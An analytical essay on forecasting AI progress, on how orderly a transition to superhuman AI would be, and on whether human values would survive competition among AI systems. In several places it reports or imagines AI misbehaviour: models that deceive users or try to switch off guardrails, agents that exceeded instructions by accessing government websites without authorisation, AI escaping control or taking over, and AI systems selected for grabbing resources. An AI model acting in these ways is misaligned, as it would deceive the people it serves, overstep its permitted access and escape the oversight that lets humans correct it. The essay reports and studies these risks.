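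Even people who follow AI closely have made the same mistake. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her forecast from that January of METR's time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it completes half the time. The record was then about 5 hours. She expected it to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be no more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If the horizon then doubled every four months, it would reach almost 70 hours by December.

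But the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom of that range is barely above the old record, and the top is far above what Cotra expected for December. She still concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

Some forecasters have instead overestimated progress. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls finding some fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes.

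Forecasters surveyed about AI in 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, but it reached 81 percent. They made the opposite error about the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about twice what they predicted.

### *AI 2027* against events

The most detailed public forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later because they allowed for many much slower futures. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading it as an 80th-percentile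 scenario, meaning that about four-fifths of possible futures would be slower. Events somewhat slower than the scenario would therefore match the forecasters' expectations.

The group graded its own predictions in February 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than companies in the scenario reached that value.

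One grade depends on whether the growth in time horizons is compared with the group's published curve, which contained an error, or with its original model. Time horizons grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve, which makes the forecast look much too fast, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model, which makes it look almost perfect.

Dividing the scenario's timetable by a pace of 65 percent puts the transition from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Later data raised the estimated pace to about 75 percent, which moves the transition to between August 2027 and December 2028. By August 2026 the group thought events were running at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

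But METR's later assessment of Anthropic put actual progress ahead of the scenario on the measure that matters most for self-improvement. METR calculated that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months before the scenario reached that level.

The scenario looks much less accurate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares it with the length of tasks that AI completes in real work inside AI companies, at an 80 percent success rate. The scenario's tasks are 111 times as long as those measured at OpenAI and 114 times as long as those at Google. A factor of 111 is nearly seven doublings, so at one doubling every four months, real work would be more than two years behind the scenario.

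Much of that gap probably comes from the difference between tests and jobs. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear standard of success, and METR warns that real work is messier and that horizons in different fields may differ by several orders of magnitude. But Naam also reports that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or METR's trend implied, which the difference between tests and jobs doesn't explain. If the gap keeps widening, forecasts based on tests will give dates that are too early for anything that depends on ordinary work.

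### The revisions of November 2026

METR's assessment also led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast dates. The table shows the dates given by Kokotajlo, the member who expects the fastest progress. An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is harder to build, and a company would prefer it to a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

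| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

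His colleagues' forecasts moved further. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave Halstead's median for the automated coder as January 2029 and Lifland's as January 2030, with Lifland giving only a 10 percent chance before June 2027. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the harder milestone would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

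Paul Christiano, who has long argued for a gradual takeoff and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in an interview with Patel (2026) that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. He put the risk of AI taking over in that time closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He said that what had been a hypothetical future risk was now a severe risk over the next 6 to 12 months.

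A good forecast can have big revisions, but their direction should be unpredictable, because a forecaster who knew which way the next revision would go should have made it already. Kokotajlo's dates first moved later, then earlier three times in a row during 2026. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so they are weak evidence of bias.

A better reason for concern is how much the evidence surprised the group. In August, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion. In August they had also taken some comfort from the similar dates that three methods gave for the automated coder, but they had to revise their forecasts less than three months later.

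In November they again used several methods, which mostly put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The methods aren't independent, because several use figures from Anthropic and one keeps only the runs of their earlier model that match METR's finding. If METR's estimate is too high, many of these dates are too early.

The group's simplest August model shows how easily such dates change. It starts with the factor by which AI speeds up coding and subtracts one, since a factor of 1 means no help. It then assumes the remainder doubles at regular intervals until the automated coder arrives, when coding is 20 times as fast as it would be without AI. Kokotajlo estimated a current factor of 2 and a doubling time of five months. The remainder must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes four and a quarter doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May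 2028.

But the evidence was consistent with very different inputs. A METR experiment had found factors of up to 1.2, which METR thought were too low, while Anthropic's staff reported a factor of about 4. Staff surveys also suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months. The table applies the same calculation to these figures.

| Speed-up of coding in August 2026 | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
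|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2 times | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 times | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The dates span two years, even though the assumptions behind them differ only on how much AI was already helping and how quickly that help was growing. Models with a feedback loop are even more sensitive, because a small change in the returns to research can make the difference between an explosion and a slowdown.

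This supports Mowshowitz's complaint in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that many people were revising views they should have revised earlier. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI had already said enough about their internal progress that nobody should have needed METR to confirm it. He still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

The November revisions were reasonable responses to important evidence, but they show that the earlier ranges were too narrow. Anyone planning around the new dates should expect them to move by a year or more too, in either direction.

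Even the outcome may not settle who forecast well, because one event can't show whether a person's probabilities are generally sound. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Kokotajlo gives more than a 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, gives about 20 percent. Someone who had trusted the two equally should favour Erdil by only about 1.6 to 1 (80 percent against 50) if there is no explosion by then, and Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1 (50 percent against 20) if there is one.

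### Why forecasting may get harder

METR calculates a time horizon by giving an AI many tasks of different lengths and fitting a curve to its success rate. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. If the AI completes nearly all the tasks, the crossing point lies near or beyond the longest of them, and a few lucky or unlucky results can move it a long way. In May 2026 METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, saying that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks.

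Kinniment and colleagues tried to solve this problem in their update of 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, AIs had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In another, AIs graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

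Those failures matter to a forecast of self-improvement, because choosing a promising line of research also takes judgement. But when no model produces anything useful on a benchmark, the results don't show how fast AI is improving, just as they wouldn't if every model passed. The next model might design a useful test, or it might take years. Forecasters' benchmarks are therefore becoming too easy to measure progress in the skills AI has, and are still too hard to measure progress in some of the skills it lacks.

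Longer tasks are also more expensive to calibrate, because METR normally has to pay experts to do a task to find out how long it takes them. For some tasks it uses estimates instead. As time horizons get longer, more of the tasks near the limit of what the best models can do have only estimated times.

Companies keep much of the other evidence private. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario, their best guess was that no company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, but they could not be sure. Even METR, which saw Anthropic's internal data, had to withhold most of its best evidence.

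Public measurements also arrive late. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and publishes a horizon only once the model is public. If horizons double every four months and a company waits four months before it releases a model, the published horizon is half the current one. In an explosion the doubling time would shrink, so the same delay would hide more and more progress.

### How far regular trends can help

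The best argument for forecasting is that broad measures of AI capabilities have followed fairly smooth curves. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The Epoch Capabilities Index also rose along a nearly straight line for most of the past two years. Someone who extended these curves would have made fewer large mistakes than someone who expected AI to stall.

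The estimated growth rate of the horizons also changes little under different methods. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's calculation while allowing for errors in the human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast by about five months if the horizons double every four months.

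However, multiplying a time horizon by the same factor may not always be equally hard. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth may have been easy. But if horizons kept growing as fast once tasks became harder, AI's underlying ability must have been improving faster than before.

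The growth of time horizons has also sped up. By ryan_greenblatt's estimates, the doubling time was about 210 days over the longer record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and METR's more recent plot showed a doubling about every four months. Over two years, horizons that double every seven months grow about elevenfold, while those that double every four months grow 64-fold. A forecaster who relied on the older rate would have expected growth to take two years when the faster rate produces it in about fourteen months.

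Even a perfect forecast of the curve would not give the date of an explosion, because nobody knows how long a horizon an AI needs before it can replace human engineers or researchers. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that, after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the length of tasks an automated coder would need to complete with 80 percent reliability from about three years to one year. At his estimated doubling time of four months, this change alone brought the date forward by about six months. By August the group doubted whether any finite horizon would be enough, and had begun to rely more on estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers.

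## Would the transition be orderly?

A transition to superhuman AI becomes disorderly when many companies, governments and armies make important choices faster than courts, regulators and voters can check or correct them.

The transition can be disorderly even if AI capability follows a smooth curve that everyone predicted. Suppose a legislature needs two years to notice a problem, pass a law and start enforcing it. If capability doubles every two years, the law takes effect when AI is twice as capable as the systems that prompted it. If capability doubles every four months, AI is 64 times as capable by then. Lawmakers who trusted the forecast could start early, but they would have to agree on rules for systems that nobody had seen and that had not yet harmed anyone.

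Knowing when things will happen can also make people more reckless. In 1914, Europe's general staffs had detailed plans for mobilising by rail, so each knew how far it would fall behind by waiting. Less than two weeks after Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia, five great powers were at war. Historians dispute how much the railway plans contributed, but more accurate plans probably wouldn't have kept the peace. The gradual takeoff that Christiano expects could likewise be disorderly if competitors can see how far they would fall behind by waiting.

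### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. They estimate that the amount of thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount done by humans. Once the two amounts are about equal, total research effort should therefore start growing much faster.

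At 5 percent a year, research effort grows about 130-fold in a century. To grow that much in ten years, it would have to increase by 63 percent a year, which is well below AI's present growth rate. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, was growing more than tenfold a year. They expect more research effort to speed up mathematics and computer science most, while drug development and particle physics lag because their experiments are slow or expensive.

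To show what such a decade might be like, they compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. On that timeline, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis comes in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days.

In the real crisis, President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles on 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade six days later. His advisers spent much of those six days arguing about whether to bomb the missile sites. If events had moved ten times as fast, they would have had about 14 hours, including time for sleep, and Kennedy would later have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled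 with far more risks".

If everything sped up equally, including thought and conversation, the same events would simply happen sooner. The danger is that some things would stay slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology advances at its historical pace but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Institutions have fixed schedules too. In 2020, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. If technology moved ten times as fast, it would change as much in those 15 days as it now does in five months.

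AI advisers could help people decide faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think they might help a lot. But people would still have to read the advice, trust it and persuade others. Some of the hardest decisions may also come before AI is good enough to advise on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building and testing AI tools for negotiation and decision-making now, so that governments know how to use them before time is short.

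### Failure without a single cause

In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research describes how this kind of pressure could end in disaster even if everyone behaves reasonably. He calls this his median scenario for catastrophe but thinks AI could also turn out very well.

The scenario begins with AI that is very useful and mostly behaves as intended. It sometimes deceives its users or tries to switch off its guardrails, but the guardrails usually work, and no single accident seems bad enough to justify stopping. At least three companies are within six months of one another, and their methods leak, so none can slow down without falling behind. Governments have passed no major safety laws. The armed forces help protect the companies but have not taken them over, and nobody is quite sure who is in charge.

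Over the next six months to three years, AI goes from there to superintelligence, and five dangers grow at once. Countries may go to war because one fears that another is pulling ahead. A malicious group may use AI to create a pandemic. One company may become too powerful for any government to control, or one country may become able to dominate the rest. The AI itself may escape human control. Companies and governments keep going because of their rivals. They fail to coordinate, one of the dangers turns into an irreversible catastrophe, and everyone blames someone else.

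Hobbhahn's chain of events needs two conditions. First, developers must be able to control AI well enough to gain a big strategic advantage from it, but not well enough to control superintelligence. Second, progress must be slow enough for human decisions to matter but fast enough to put people under great pressure. If safety methods kept working up to superintelligence, or if the last stage took decades, events would probably not unfold this way.

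If both conditions hold, the number of dangers becomes a problem in itself. Suppose the five dangers are independent and the world has a 90 percent chance of surviving each. Its chance of surviving them all is then only 59 percent. In practice the dangers would affect one another. Governments that handle one well may handle the others well too, which improves the odds, but a cabinet trying to prevent a war has less time to deal with a rogue AI. Hobbhahn admits that he finds the scenario unsatisfying because it gives him no single problem to work on first.

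The transition could be disorderly even without an intelligence explosion. In a story one reader posted below the essay, AI only doubles the speed of AI research, and superintelligence is still a decade away. Cheap robots cause mass unemployment, and people who want their jobs back reject a basic income. The government bans automation, but the jobs don't return because countries that still allow it win the export markets.

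### The case for slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for an orderly transition. They argue that a new AI method changes society only after developers have turned it into products and people have changed how they work. Each step limits how fast change can happen, so they expect the transformation to take decades.

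Electricity followed this course. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from installing electric machinery until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. AI adoption also looks slower when measured by hours of use instead of number of users. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

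Safety concerns slow adoption further. One tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. After failures like that, people have reason to be careful, and the delay gives them time to write rules. For example, automated trading probably contributed to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, which led to new curbs such as automatic trading halts.

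Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition has to make companies careless. Regulators ended dangerous competition among steamboat operators, meatpackers and airlines by making companies bear the cost of poor safety. Among self-driving car developers, the cautious Waymo has done better than Cruise and Uber, which had worse safety records.

The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives a counterexample. Two days before writing of the paper began, the operators of what the paper calls the world's most influential website had released an untested update. Many highly influential organisations do not have to follow the kind of strict safety rules that hospitals do.

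AI companies are the most important exception. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they think risks arise mainly when people deploy AI. But a company can use a new model in its own research long before hospitals or factories adopt it. Use of AI coding in OpenAI's research rose sharply within months, while electricity took decades to change factories. The essay also leaves out military AI, where outside regulation may be hardest. Because Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff, they mostly give reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen, rather than reasons to think one would be orderly.

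They have since limited their claim. In May 2026 they published a second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute, in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them about jobs, since American unemployment was still below 5 percent and economic growth was about average, but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They replied that their argument about slow adoption had never covered misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before causing harm. They wrote that they did not expect the transition to be "smooth by default", and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk.

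Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy is resilience, making society better at withstanding attacks and recovering from them. Software developers did this after the first internet worms by paying people to report flaws and distributing fixes faster. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that resilience requires many agencies and legislators to work together, and that the American government is bad at this. Their case for order therefore depends on the institutions that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect to be too slow.

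Slow institutions could make the transition either more or less orderly. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) notes that even a rapid explosion inside the AI companies could take far longer to change daily life, because businesses must redesign their work and governments must develop expertise. That delay would protect most people from sudden change for a while, but it would also leave the AI companies with few outside checks.

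### Altman's smooth curve

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects people to cope because they get used to things. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he observed that people soon went from marvelling at an AI-written paragraph to wondering when AI would write a novel. He described progress as one smooth curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

That accurately describes exponential growth. But an exponential curve is smooth whether it doubles every ten years or every ten days, so its smoothness doesn't show whether people can keep up.

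Altman wrote that progress would be very different if AI could do a decade's research in a month. He did not promise that everything would go well, and he wrote that the best path required solving the alignment problem and then spreading access to superintelligence widely. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz complained that Altman was still trying to convince readers that things would be fine, when by default they clearly would not be.

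Fifteen months later, in September 2026, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals (Siddiqui 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). That month he also warned publicly that companies did not yet have adequate safeguards for their most capable systems. He had previously relied on society to adapt to the pace of AI, but now he thought the pace might have to change.

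### Who could stop in 2026

Competition gives every company a reason to keep going. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, warned that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Downes's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a commentary on Dario Amodei's essay of the same name, quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but achieve little else. Hobbhahn had thought it extremely unlikely that any company would pause voluntarily.

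Two companies then paused. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October. It had disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. During the pause, it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at its tasks. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

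Anthropic's delay was longer but narrower. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

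The table shows the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much such measures would slow AI down, from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). During a waiting period, a company may not use a newly developed model to improve later models. The estimates assume that waiting periods apply throughout the takeoff. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, and Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

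| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

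Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. Even so, six weeks without pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only about a twentieth of that time, because the rest of the company's research continues. When pretraining starts in January, the researchers can use whatever they discovered in the meantime. A waiting period has more effect because it slows the feedback loop and applies again each time a better model arrives.

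Even repeated delays may slow AI development only slightly. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would take AI to a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks, and probably less, because Anthropic could keep using its older models while it waited. Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

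If Lifland's estimate is about right, Anthropic also gave up very little of its lead, so the delay is weak evidence that the company would accept a much larger loss. OpenAI's pause covered more of its most advanced work but lasted only 11 days.

A pause can also be judged by what the company gains from it. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, it will still have that protection in January. Stopping once also teaches a company how to stop, and Lifland values the 14-day period partly as practice. By that standard, the events of 2026 count against the gloomiest part of Hobbhahn's scenario, but they do not show that anyone could hold back an intelligence explosion for long.

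### The closing window

On 28 September, the day OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a group of prominent researchers published a warning about an intelligence explosion. The group included OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work laid much of the foundation for modern AI. Olson (2026) summarises their paper in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. The group estimates that once AI matches expert researchers, one developer could run the equivalent of millions of them. In one of their scenarios, a year's progress takes weeks. They warn that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close".

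The group was far from certain that it would happen. They listed several things that might prevent it, including shortages of computing power, diminishing returns and long training runs. They asked for independent evaluators, mandatory reporting of incidents and ways to pause some kinds of AI work.

The window might close because a company that stopped its research alone would fall further behind as AI progress sped up. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a company that stopped all its research for six weeks would give up about three months of progress at the old rate. If a year's progress came to take four weeks, it would give up 18 months, just when a stop would be most useful. If every company stopped together, none would lose its place, and the same six weeks would hold back 18 months of progress. An agreement to do this would be easier to negotiate before the explosion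 than during it.

However, governments can also intervene within weeks when a crisis worries them enough. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. But taking a model off the market does not by itself stop its developer from using it for the research that would drive an explosion.

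Attitudes within the industry can change even faster. In September, Amodei asked all AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day. Parekh adds that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, objected, and that neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea. The speed of the agreement suggests many of the chief executives had wanted to slow down but did not want to go first, though agreeing in public is much easier than accepting a binding limit.

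### One developer or many

The transition might seem more orderly with a single dominant developer. That developer could stop without losing its lead, and a regulator would have only one company to watch. Fewer developers also means fewer chances for a fatal mistake. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of making one, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 23 percent with five developers and 40 percent with ten.

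Agreement is also harder with more developers. If each of five developers independently had a 90 percent chance of joining a pause, there would be only a 59 percent chance that all five would join. But the September statements suggest that the decisions are not independent, since companies are much more willing to slow down when their rivals say they will.

But the leader of a dominant company would have enormous power and little reason to accept outside control. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that whoever controls superintelligence might use it to take over. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a careless company normally loses business, but if its AI ran almost every consumer device, one failure could do catastrophic damage before the market could respond. A transition led by a monopoly could therefore be orderly at first but leave nobody able to correct the company's most serious mistakes.

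Most of the proposals try to avoid this by spreading power. MacAskill and Moorhouse want democratic countries to share data centres and chip production. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan, published by the AI Futures Project in July, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan would involve more companies and countries, slow their research and make them more open about it. Unless a limit applied to everyone, adding developers would bring back the race in Hobbhahn's scenario.

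Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, hopes that competition can make companies safer. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best when Anthropic is ahead, which also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this encourages Anthropic's rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. He considers even Anthropic's own safety standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the safety gains justify the race to superintelligence.

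A developer can use its lead to be careful, but only once. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Even a company that controlled all American AI could not stop for longer than that without letting a Chinese rival catch up. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants American companies to pause as soon as possible while their government negotiates with China, and to resume as slowly as they safely can if the talks fail. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He would rather limit the speed of development at home, hold talks, and keep restricting chip exports to China.

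Both plans need someone outside the companies who can see what they are doing and make all of them slow down. Such an overseer would do more to keep the transition orderly than any particular number of developers would. But *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by company employees, said in July that the technical and legal tools to control the pace of the whole field did not yet exist.

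## Would what people value survive it?

In an orderly transition, companies and governments would avoid wars and accidents, everyone would have time to adapt, and the first superhuman AI systems would treat people fairly well. Even then, competition among those systems and their successors could gradually destroy most of what people care about, without any one event that people would call a disaster. Versions of this argument are older than modern AI, and its critics disagree about which step is wrong.

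### Takeover, drift and lock-in

In a sudden takeover, AI systems seize control against people's wishes, and their goals then determine what happens. In value drift, the goals that steer a society or a population of AI systems change gradually, without anyone having chosen the result. In deliberate lock-in, a government, a company or an AI picks certain values and uses its power to make them permanent.

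Defending against one of these risks can make another more likely. Spreading control of AI among many companies and countries makes lock-in harder, but they may compete so hard that everyone's values drift. A single world authority could prevent that drift, but it could also lock in whatever its leaders believed.

### The selection argument

The argument for drift starts from most of what optimists about a smooth takeoff expect. In this scenario, early AI systems are reasonably kind, and experiments on them show fairly well how stronger ones will behave. Defences catch any AI that tries to seize power, and the law protects the Earth and people's property. But nobody has found a way to guarantee that an AI's goals survive endless copying and redesign, and no authority controls every AI system.

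Under those conditions, AI systems would evolve. They vary because different owners want different things and each redesign can change a system's goals. They reproduce, since anyone with spare chips can quickly copy an AI, and the copy has the same goals as the original. They also compete for chips, energy and raw materials. Systems that are better at gaining these resources, and more inclined to use them to make copies, become a larger share of the population. If concern for people uses resources that could have gone into growth, the systems that have it will see their share shrink.

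For example, suppose some AI systems spend part of their resources on human welfare and therefore grow 5 percent less per generation than the others, by a factor of 1.9 when the others double. If they start with 99 percent of all resources, they hold about 37 percent after 100 generations and 0.35 percent after 200. The table shows how their share depends on how much growth they give up.

| Growth lost per generation | Share after 50 generations | After 100 | After 200 | Generations until they hold less than half |
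|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 97% | 93% | 458 |
| 5% | 88% | 37% | 0.35% | 90 |
| 10% | 34% | 0.26% | under 0.00001% | 44 |

Starting with a larger share of resources helps the caring systems little. If they begin with all but a millionth of the resources, they still lose their majority after 270 generations at a 5 percent disadvantage. Making almost every early AI caring would therefore only delay that loss, unless the caring ones also prevented the exceptions from multiplying.

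A hundred human generations take about 2,500 years, but a hundred AI generations would take just over eight years if each lasted a month and less than two if each lasted a week. Some people who accept the whole argument guess that most biological humans would die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years of even a fairly benign and smooth takeoff.

However, the caring systems' share of resources can shrink without the amount they hold shrinking. If total resources grew about 290-fold over the 200 generations, these systems would end up with as much as they had at the start. The danger is greatest once AI systems have claimed all the resources within reach, because one system can then grow only by taking resources from another. People might live very well until then and see no reason to intervene.

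Moderate kindness may not protect the weak when taking their property is easy. The United States repeatedly moved Native Americans onto worse land as it expanded, and returned some land only after its control was secure. Many of the people involved had ordinary human morals. An AI that cares slightly about people might likewise respect their claim to the Earth for years and then find a reason to make an exception.

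### Bostrom's two dystopias

Bostrom made an early version of the selection argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one of his scenarios, people copy their minds into computers and then modify the copies. These minds find it efficient to hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules, much as a company hires contractors. Competition favours the minds that hand over the most. The result might eventually be an enormously productive economy in which nobody is conscious.

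In his other scenario, the workers are conscious but have no fun. People spend much of their time on humour, love, games, art and conversation. Bostrom suggested that some of these activities helped our ancestors partly because they displayed qualities that were hard to fake. Minds that could show their abilities more efficiently might gain nothing from these activities. The winners might spend their lives on what he called "non-stop high-intensity drudgery".

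He didn't claim that either would happen. He argued that evolution favors whatever reproduces, whether or not it is worth having. He thought that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, could reliably control the process. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a democratic world government.

### Why losing one value might be enough

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future that did not inherit human morals reliably and in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. If he is right, competition could leave a future with little of worth even if it removed only some human values, which makes the selection argument more worrying.

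Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. A mind that shared every human value except the wish not to do the same thing repeatedly might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not care whether it had really done so. A third might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although he wasn't sure that such a mind is possible. Each mind has almost all human values, yet he considers all three futures nearly worthless.

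The claim depends on how values combine. Suppose a good future has ten ingredients, such as consciousness, variety and friendship, each scored from 0 to 1. If the future's total value is the average of the scores, a future that scores 0 on one ingredient and 1 on the others keeps 90 percent of the possible value. If the total is the product of the scores, that future is worth nothing, and even scoring 0.9 on all ten leaves only 35 percent. Yudkowsky says that more than one ingredient multiplies the value of the rest in this way, but he does not say that all of them do. Consciousness is the most convincing case, since without it nobody would benefit from the rest.

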